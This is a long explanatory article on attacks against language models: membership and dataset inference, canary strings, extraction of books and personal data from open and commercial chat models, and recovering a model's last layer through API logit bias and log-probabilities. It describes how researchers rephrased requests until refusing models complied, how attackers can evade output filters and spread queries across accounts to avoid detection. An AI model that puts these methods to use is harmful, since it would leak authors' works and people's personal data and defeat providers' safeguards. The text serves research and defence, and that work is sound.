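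*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the signal more cleanly. It took a Pythia model saved partway through training and used texts from before that point as members and texts from after it as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance, and blind classifiers could not tell them apart. Six published attacks also failed to do so, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the margin of error was wide enough that the tests could have missed a very weak signal, such as an AUC of 0.52.

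In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training with the same data in the same order, except for a few thousand inserted documents. They chose each inserted document by coin flip from a pair similar in source, length and difficulty. The institute's released model was a nearly perfect reference because it had undergone the same training without the insertions.

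Training once on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% relative to a paired document left out of training. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more. But an outsider judging a single document has no partner to compare it with, and the gains varied between documents by more than the average gain. For single documents, the AUC was 0.767, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the test identified only 3.8% of members. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would have been non-members. Attacks without a reference model did far worse, with average log-probability alone giving an AUC of 0.519.

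When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they identified 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. They identified more of the papers that were repeated in the training data: 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

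Attack methods are still improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a true-positive rate more than 25% higher than strong earlier methods at low false-alarm rates. But that relative improvement would raise a true-positive rate of 3.8% to only about 5%. For most long documents that appear once, having more documents would help the outsider more than a better attack would.

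### From one document to a collection

Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single documents, and that the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves with the same spread. If d is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUC of 0.55 gives d = 0.178. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a test on one document would catch just 1.6% of members.

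Now suppose an author has n documents that she suspects were in the training data and n similar ones that certainly weren't. She compares the average scores of the two groups. Chance makes the difference between the averages vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n). For a 1% false-alarm rate, she needs a difference of at least 2.33 of these standard deviations. To have a 90% chance of detecting real training use, known as 90% power, the expected difference must be another 1.28 above that. So

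n = 2 × (2.33 + 1.28)² / d² ≈ 820.

| AUC on one document | Members caught one at a time, at a 1% false-alarm rate | Documents needed in each group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.1% | 21,000 |
| 0.55 | 1.6% | 820 |
| 0.60 | 2.5% | 200 |
| 0.70 | 5.7% | 47 |

Halving the signal quadruples the number of documents needed, as with the tilted word choice. The author also needs more documents because she doesn't know how untrained texts score. If she already knew their average score, she would need only about 410 suspect documents and no comparison group.

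Maini and colleagues turned this idea into a method called dataset inference. The author supplies suspect texts and a private set of comparable texts that the developer can't have used, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities scores every text with 52 membership attacks, many of them close variants. No single attack works on all kinds of writing, so the third party uses half of the texts to learn how to weight the scores to separate the two groups. It then applies those weights to the other half and runs a standard statistical test on the combined scores. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model hadn't trained on the suspect texts.

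Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models with 20 kinds of text, including scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. With 1,000 texts, it identified the training data in every case, with p-values below their threshold of 0.1 and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the 20 kinds, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared two sets of texts the model had never trained on, the p-value never fell below the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 still allows one false accusation in ten such comparisons, and 20 clean results can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

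Later experiments support the main finding. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted the method and concluded that membership inference works on language models, but only when the outsider tests multiple documents together. In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. At the stricter standard used in the table, the same formula gives about 26.

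The researchers' numbers are so low because they had an unusually good reference and a partner for each document. When they used a reference that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, it worked almost as well, and they needed 14 pairs. With the public version of the model from just before the 50-billion-token stage, the reference an outsider could most easily get, they needed 87.

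A provider has little chance of noticing such a test, because each query contains an ordinary document and each reply is a list of probabilities with nothing to filter. If the model's weights are public, the outsider can run the test on their own computer. A provider that keeps its weights private can refuse to return probabilities, but this only makes the test harder. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that works without probabilities, unless the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect texts. The method in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) needs only the words the model produces. The outsider trains the model further on part of the collection and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the model originally trained on the collection.

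Even differential privacy offers less protection against such a test, because its limit loosens as the collection grows.

### Can such a test prove training use?

An author who sues a developer has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on her texts. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that she usually can't. To measure the false-positive rate directly, she would have to retrain the model without her texts, which would be prohibitively expensive even if she knew the rest of the training data. Dataset inference instead compares the suspect texts with texts the developer never had, but the two sets must be alike in every respect except their possible use in training. Articles published after the training cutoff differ in date, and earlier drafts differ in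 quality because authors revise their work before publishing it.

Even a perfect set of drafts may not prevent a false positive. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every passage of the books from its training data. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in those passages, because the training data still includes reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about the character. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

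The OLMo experiment supports this worry. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted still gained 0.042 nats per token because the model had trained on other scientific papers. That is nearly twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these papers with StackExchange posts that were also never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers wouldn't have helped, because pooling averages out random variation but strengthens the evidence for any systematic difference between the groups, whatever its cause.

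One response is to generate the comparison texts with a language model. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the original statistical test then flagged texts the model hadn't trained on as training data, with a p-value below 0.001, because the test detected the difference between human and generated writing. Adding a calibration step corrected the error in that experiment, but an author in court would have to show that calibration had fully corrected for this difference in her own texts.

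Zhang and colleagues propose a better solution, building in the comparison before publication. The author picks a string at random from a list of, say, 1,000 and hides it in the code of her web page, where readers won't see it. This hidden string is called a canary. Once the model is out, she ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model gives them. If the developer didn't train on her page, the canary is no more likely to rank near the top than any other string. If she claims that the developer trained on her page only when the canary ranks in the top 10, her false-alarm rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. For a list of N strings and a cutoff of k, the rate is at most k/N.

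This guarantee requires no reference model or knowledge of the training data, because all the randomness comes from the author's own draw. It also holds when she combines the results from many strings, even if no single result would prove anything. Suppose she puts a different random string on each of 100 pages and counts how many rank in the top half of their lists. If the developer used none of the pages, she should expect about 50, and the chance of 65 or more is less than 0.2%.

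She must show that she drew the strings at random before publication, because otherwise she could pick whichever ones the model happened to favour. The strings must also be meaningless, so that they don't influence what other people write. Developers may strip such text out of the pages they collect, and canaries don't help with anything already published.

An author can also watermark her text by subtly favouring certain words according to a secret key. A model that trains on enough of her text picks up some of that preference. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the preference is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, but that is far more than one author could contribute to a large model's original training data.

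*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that existing texts already contain. Code repositories and technical forums have many of these, including shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the long codes that programs compute to identify files. Anyone who knows the format can generate as many alternatives as they like. The researchers took 100 real strings from each collection, generated 127 alternatives for each, and tested whether the real strings ranked unusually among their alternatives. On three Pythia models and an OLMo model, the p-values were below 0.01 for every collection from the training data and between 0.066 and 0.96 for collections the models hadn't trained on.

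Some of these results are stronger than the individual signals would suggest. On StackExchange strings, none of the six attacks listed for the largest Pythia model had an AUC above 0.51, and at that level 100 strings should be far too few for a significant result. Yet the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. The classifier that combined the scores may have found a pattern that no single attack measures. It may also have found some difference between the real strings and the generated ones. Rossi and colleagues showed that even the wrong mix of capital and small letters in the generated strings was enough to cause false accusations.

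Natural identifiers are also less protected from copying than a hidden canary. Other people may have copied a wallet address or a file's code onto their own sites, so a model can learn the string without training on the claimant's page.

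## Books and personal data drawn out of chat models

Training-data extraction makes a model reproduce text from its training data. Unlike membership inference, it doesn't require the outsider to have the text already. This leak is easier to notice than a biased word choice, because anyone who knows a novel will recognise a page of it in a reply. But a reply seldom holds more than a few pages, so an outsider who wants the whole book has to collect it from dozens or hundreds of replies.

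### Why models memorise some passages

A model has memorised a passage when its weights encode the passage specifically enough to give the exact wording an unusually high probability. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 8%, the model will write a 50-token passage about once in 10⁵⁵ tries. In the OLMo experiment, training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more likely, which makes a 50-token passage only 2.7 times as likely. For the model to write the passage once in 200 tries, each token needs a probability of about 90%.

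*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models reach such probabilities more often for text that appears many times in the training data, and that large models do so more often than small ones. The effect of repetition favours famous books, since people quote them and post copies.

Longer prompts can also extract more of a book, because more context narrows down what comes next. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested how much of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* they could extract from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They could extract about 12.5% of the novel when each prompt contained 50 tokens of it, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. From a novel published after Meta had finished training the model, they could extract only the copyright notice,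 even with longer prompts.

### Early extractions of personal data

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The team used membership inference to pick out 1,800 suspicious samples and confirmed that 604 of them reproduced training data. Of these, 32 contained someone's contact details.

Chat models are harder to attack in this way because their makers train them to answer questions, not to continue a text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this training in ChatGPT with a simple, repetitive prompt unrelated to the text it drew out. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of at least 50 tokens. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, so they confirmed the passages by finding exact matches in a large collection of web text. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal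 information. The longest passage was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

A phone number is much shorter than a book, so one output can reveal all of it. But the outsider in these experiments couldn't choose whose number came out, and used many outputs to find a leaked number rather than to piece one together.

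### One try or thousands

In the standard test of extraction, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Researchers often run this test only once, with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token.

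Chat models usually draw tokens at random instead of always picking the most likely one. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a passage except one, where it gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%. The greedy test will fail every time. With random draws, a user has a 40% chance of getting the passage on each try and a 92% chance of getting it at least once in five tries.

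*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each independent try, the chance that the passage appears at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of reproducing a passage on each try, about 2,300 tries give a 90% chance of getting the passage at least once. Researchers who can see the token probabilities can calculate p from a single pass through the passage, without repeated sampling.

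Extraction is harder than the formula suggests for an outsider who doesn't have the text. On average, 2,300 replies will contain two or three correct copies of the passage, but the outsider can't tell them from the wrong ones. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights, however, can control how it chooses tokens. A more systematic search can then find some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 random tries.

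### Whole books in downloadable models

Cooper and colleagues calculated these probabilities for 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The researchers started a new test every ten characters, giving the model 50 tokens of a book and calculating the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the second 50 tokens as extractable if the chance was at least 0.1%.

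Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised a few books almost completely. Its extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. They covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 to 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

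False positives are unlikely to explain these results. When the researchers ran the same test on a novel from 2025, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had even a trillionth of the required probability.

A test that supplies 50 tokens from a book at a time doesn't show that someone without the book could extract the text. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first six tokens of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They intervened only to insert a chapter heading whenever it would have stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

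Few books come out so easily, and a model can memorise text that nobody could extract in practice. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have trained on. The model gave no passage of the newer novel's own prose a probability above 10⁻²¹. Passages above that level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which the researchers took as evidence that the model had memorised them. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage.

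### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can filter its replies and train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues tested these safeguards in August and September 2025 on four commercial models and 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers varied the request until it worked. For *Harry Potter*, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

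The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are their results for *Harry Potter*, with the yield per request estimated from the length of the book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest passage (words) | Words of the book per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
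| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 | about 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 | about 350 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 | about 1,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 | about 100 |

Claude's longest passage spanned dozens of replies. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Most runs recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. But Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The first step failed on all four models with a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of them to have trained on it.

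GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more memorised text by starting again from the first sentence of each chapter and repeating requests that the model had refused. This version of the attack required them to have more of the book beforehand.

The researchers notified the four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, although the researchers don't attribute this to their findings. When they checked again on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four.

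### What filters miss

A verbatim filter compares a reply with a store of protected text and blocks the reply if the two share a long enough run of words. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, often ran into Google's version. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty reply with a notice that named the book and gave the start and end of the match. The researchers inferred that Google keeps copies of these books to check replies against.

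If a provider sets the required run of matching words too short, the filter will block common phrases and legitimate quotations. If it sets the run at 50 words, for example, the filter will miss shorter copied passages and near-copies with one word in every 40 changed. In the test on *The Da Vinci Code*, counting near-copies raised the share of the book that an outsider could extract within 100,000 tries from 12.3% to 18.7%.

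A filter that checks each reply alone also can't detect that one reply continues another. Ahmed and colleagues found that limiting reply length helped them evade filters, and they often made hundreds of requests in a row without encountering any safeguard.

A provider that pooled an account's replies could notice requests that move through a book in order. It could also record which parts of each book the account has received and raise an alarm when they total, say, 5%. At about 150 words per request, the run that extracted *Harry Potter* from Claude would have passed this limit after about 26 of its 480 requests. The GPT-4.1 run stopped at 4%, so it would never have reached the limit. Twenty-five accounts could also each take a different 4% of the book without reaching it, unless the provider also pooled queries across accounts.

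The extraction experiments measured what models reveal and didn't test a detector of this kind, so they don't show how often one would flag a student who discusses the same novel for weeks. The copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers have brought against OpenAI provides some indirect evidence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. If ordinary use produces so few matches, an account with dozens of matches to one book would stand out. But the figure comes from a party to the case, and it doesn't show how much of any one work an account collected over several conversations.

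OpenAI may already have some of the tools for such a detector. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers accuse the company of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content.

Pooling does less to protect personal data. A phone number is too short for a filter that looks for long runs of words, and it isn't part of a larger work that an outsider would extract passage by passage. A provider can recognise the format, but it would need a list of real numbers to tell a leaked number from an invented one. With open-weight models, the provider has no record of the outputs.

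### What counts as extraction

The standard test gives the model half of the text being tested, so anyone who wanted to get a book this way would already need half of it. The test can still prove that the model memorised the other half, as long as the prompt doesn't give away the answer. This limitation matters much more when judging whether people could use the model instead of buying the book.

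*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper by Liu and colleagues, has been the subject of a dispute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training them further to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models detailed summaries of passages from 81 other books, sampled 100 replies to each summary, and pooled every run of five or more words that matched the book. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. The longest unbroken match exceeded 460 words.

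In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) called the measurement invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the three book studies described above, noted that researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can occur by chance. The summaries also gave the models the characters, the order of events and some of the original wording. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead, it still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they described as near-zero extraction. Cooper added that nobody could put the fragments in order without owning the book, and estimated that generating the GPT-4o replies alone cost about $11,500.

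The paper now breaks down matches by length, and the results support much of this criticism. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, matches of five to nine words made up 77% of the covered text, and matches of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%. But in GPT-4o's replies, matches of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which chance can't explain.

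Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much of a passage's wording its summary contained and the length of the longest match the models produced. This is some evidence that the summaries didn't cause the long matches, but it is little evidence about the short ones that make up most of the total.

Short matches can still be useful evidence if researchers know how often they occur in text the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this for OLMo 2 32B using Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction reflected ordinary predictability. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second rate came from a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

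They judge each passage by ranking its probability among those of similar passages the model hasn't seen, which limits the false-alarm rate as in the canary test. The ranking also accounts for prompts that contain the answer, because a model that only repeats its prompt will do so equally well for seen and unseen text. The seen and unseen passages must otherwise be alike, but the two Wikipedia samples differed in date, and such differences had misled earlier tests of membership inference.

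### The evidence in court

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta, finding that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. Both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Later experiments have shown this, but only for some books. Cooper and colleagues could not extract even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in the Meta case, from any model they tested.

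They argue that this variation makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorisation, since each author would need separate evidence. They also think the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the text than when it takes hundreds or thousands of prompts.

Courts elsewhere have considered whether the model itself contains a copy. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI in Germany, where a court ruled that both the text a model reproduces and the text it has memorised can infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed. In Britain, the High Court found no infringement by the image generator Stable Diffusion because the model didn't store its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that evidence of stored copies might have changed that outcome. Cooper published the critique of their study after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing it in court.

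In the New York Times case, OpenAI cites its figure of 24 reproductions in 20 million conversations as evidence that copying is rare, and says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. This doesn't contradict the extraction experiments, because the figure describes how often ChatGPT's users receive copied text, while Ahmed and colleagues measured how much someone can deliberately extract. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, and the judge had not ruled by early November 2026.

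## A model's hidden layer computed from API answers

A model's weights are a secret, and companies that sell access to a model often don't disclose even its size. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues computed the last layer of two OpenAI models, up to a mathematical ambiguity, and the exact width of three others. They used only replies from OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers' programs query its models. Every reply was correct, and none was sensitive by itself. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs, and the original attack no longer works on them.

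### Five tokens and a width of two

Most of a language model's layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers, the internal vector, whose length is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, which the model then converts into a probability. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its 100,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

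Suppose a model has five tokens and a width of two. The outsider sees only the scores in the last three columns:

| Token | Secret weights | Prompt 1, internal vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, internal vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, internal vector (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| C | 2, 0 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| D | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 3, 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

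Token A's score for prompt 1, for example, is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. The third column of scores is twice the first minus the second. The scores for any other prompt would also be a mixture of the first two columns, because the internal vector has only two numbers to vary. The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here it stays at two however many prompts the outsider tries, which reveals the internal vector's width.

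The width can be inferred only from how the columns relate to each other, not from any single column. With 1,000 replies from a model 2,048 wide, an outsider would learn only that the width is at least 1,000. Once the replies outnumber the width, the rank stops growing, which reveals the exact width.

The replies also reveal most of the matrix. The outsider can use the first two columns of scores as weights and assign the three prompts the internal vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). This substitute layer produces the same scores as the real one, but differs from it by a linear change, a two-by-two table of numbers that the scores can't determine. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer has about 410 million weights and the unknown table has about 17 million entries.

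Computers round their results, so in real replies no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. The model produces strong patterns and rounding produces weak ones, so the width is the number of patterns before the sharpest drop in strength. The strong patterns also supply the substitute matrix. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, found that in a small demonstration model of width 64, the strength fell by a factor of about 100 trillion after the 64th pattern.

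Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions at its usual numerical precision.

### Getting the scores out of an API

No commercial API returned a full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this to discourage or encourage particular words.

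These two features together were enough. When a model converts scores to probabilities, it shifts all the logarithms by the same amount, so differences between log-probabilities equal differences between scores. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside the model's usual favourite, R. For each boosted token i,

score of i − score of R = log-probability of i − log-probability of R − B.

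If the attacker adds a bias of 100 to token i and the API returns −1.5 for i and −93.5 for R, the difference is 92, so token i's normal score is 8 below R's. Each query gives four scores, so scoring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the width takes fewer queries per prompt, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models:

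| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

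OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada, with fewer than 20 million queries, and babbage, with fewer than 40 million. After allowing for the unknown linear change, the typical error in a weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness, which they described in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of token probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty replies could only have raised the count. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence of the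 model's total size, because some designs use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

### One layer, not the model

The last layer is a small part of a large model, about 1.5% of the weights in one with 70 billion parameters, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted and no obvious way to extract the one below. Their method depends on the last layer being linear, which means it only multiplies and adds. The layers below also apply nonlinear functions, so the simple relation between replies no longer holds.

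Khilar argues that much of the layers below cannot be recovered even in principle, because different weights can produce identical outputs. In one demonstration model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a lower matrix could change without affecting any score, because they acted only on inputs that never occurred. Khilar leaves open whether a similar result holds for realistic models.

An outsider might still learn to imitate a model without knowing its weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds low-rank structure in scores for whole sequences of tokens, not just for the next token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops a theory of how to learn a model with this structure through queries. In practice, someone who wants the whole model would more likely copy its abilities through distillation or steal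 the weights from a server.

### What the logs would have shown

Each query, viewed alone, would have shown only a very short prompt, an unremarkable reply and a few probabilities. The full request log would have looked much stranger, because finding a width of 2,048 with the basic method means sending more than 2,000 prompts over 500 times each, moving the bias to four new tokens each time. Few ordinary customers would have a reason to do that, so a provider that recorded the bias settings could probably have spotted it in a single account.

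The experiments don't show whether OpenAI would have noticed the queries, because it had approved them in advance. Carlini and colleagues suggested monitoring for suspicious queries but didn't test a detector, and they warned that attackers had often evaded earlier detectors of model theft. An attacker could also divide four million queries among 10,000 accounts, at 400 each, and combine the replies as if one account had received them all, because they all come from the same matrix.

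A limit on biased queries per prompt would have similar problems. The provider would have to pool all its users' queries, which creates its own privacy risk, and a limit based on the model's width would reveal that width to anyone who found the limit.

Adding noise to the scores, the usual defense for databases, protects the matrix better than the width. In a demonstration, Khilar could still recover the width when the noise was about as large as the scores, although the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. Carlini and colleagues proposed adding weak random patterns to the scores so that the model looks wider than it is, and used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

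### What providers changed

In a blog post that shares the title of the paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say they had the idea in 2020 but didn't realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified providers in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

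OpenAI kept both features, but a logit bias now affected only which token the model chose, not the log-probabilities the API returned, as a customer noticed in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. The change stopped the cheap attack, which relied on the bias to bring unlikely tokens into the top five.

A slower attack needs no log-probabilities. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, an attacker can raise another token's bias until the model switches to it. The bias at which it switches equals the gap between the two scores. By adjusting many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues needed only 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the attack that uses log-probabilities. A method that needs far fewer queries is unlikely, because a reply that shows only which of 300 tokens the model picked can reveal at most about 8 bits. They estimated that their method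 was within a factor of two of the best possible.

This slower route may still be open on some models, since OpenAI still offers the logit bias on some of its own. But Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists both the logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Google no longer returns log-probabilities for its Gemini 3 models, and a reply to J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's developer forum described this as intended. The reply gave no reason, and providers have reasons besides this attack to withhold detailed probabilities, which also help competitors with distillation.

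OpenAI's policy is less uniform across models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1 returned some log-probabilities while several other GPT-5 models rejected requests for them.

Log-probabilities can leak information even without a logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out from a single API call which number format a model used for its scores. Each format can represent only certain values, so they searched for one number that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, would give values the format allows. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest scores can also reveal, with better accuracy than chance, details of a model's input that the user's question didn't ask about.

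### Recognising a model by its scores

The structure that exposed the last layer can also identify which model produced a reply. In the five-token model, scores of 3 and −1 for tokens A and B require scores of 2, 2 and 5 for C, D and E. A reply with the same scores for A and B but a different score for any of the other three must have come from a different model. In a 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues used this test to distinguish a version of Pythia from the versions saved just before and after it in training.

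Customers could use the same test to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the model's scores change but still fit the old pattern, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the scores no longer fit, the last layer has changed.

Someone who has collected enough replies can forge this signature by inventing scores that fit the pattern. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is much harder to forge. Most models rescale the internal vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all such vectors on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and every full set of scores from the model lies on it. In tests on open models, the scores were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them,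 by several orders of magnitude.

Calculating the ellipse from replies would also determine the last layer's weights up to a rotation. But the number of replies needed grows with the square of the width, and each reply takes more queries as the width grows. At September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. They estimated that the calculation itself would take thousands of years for the largest model with their method.

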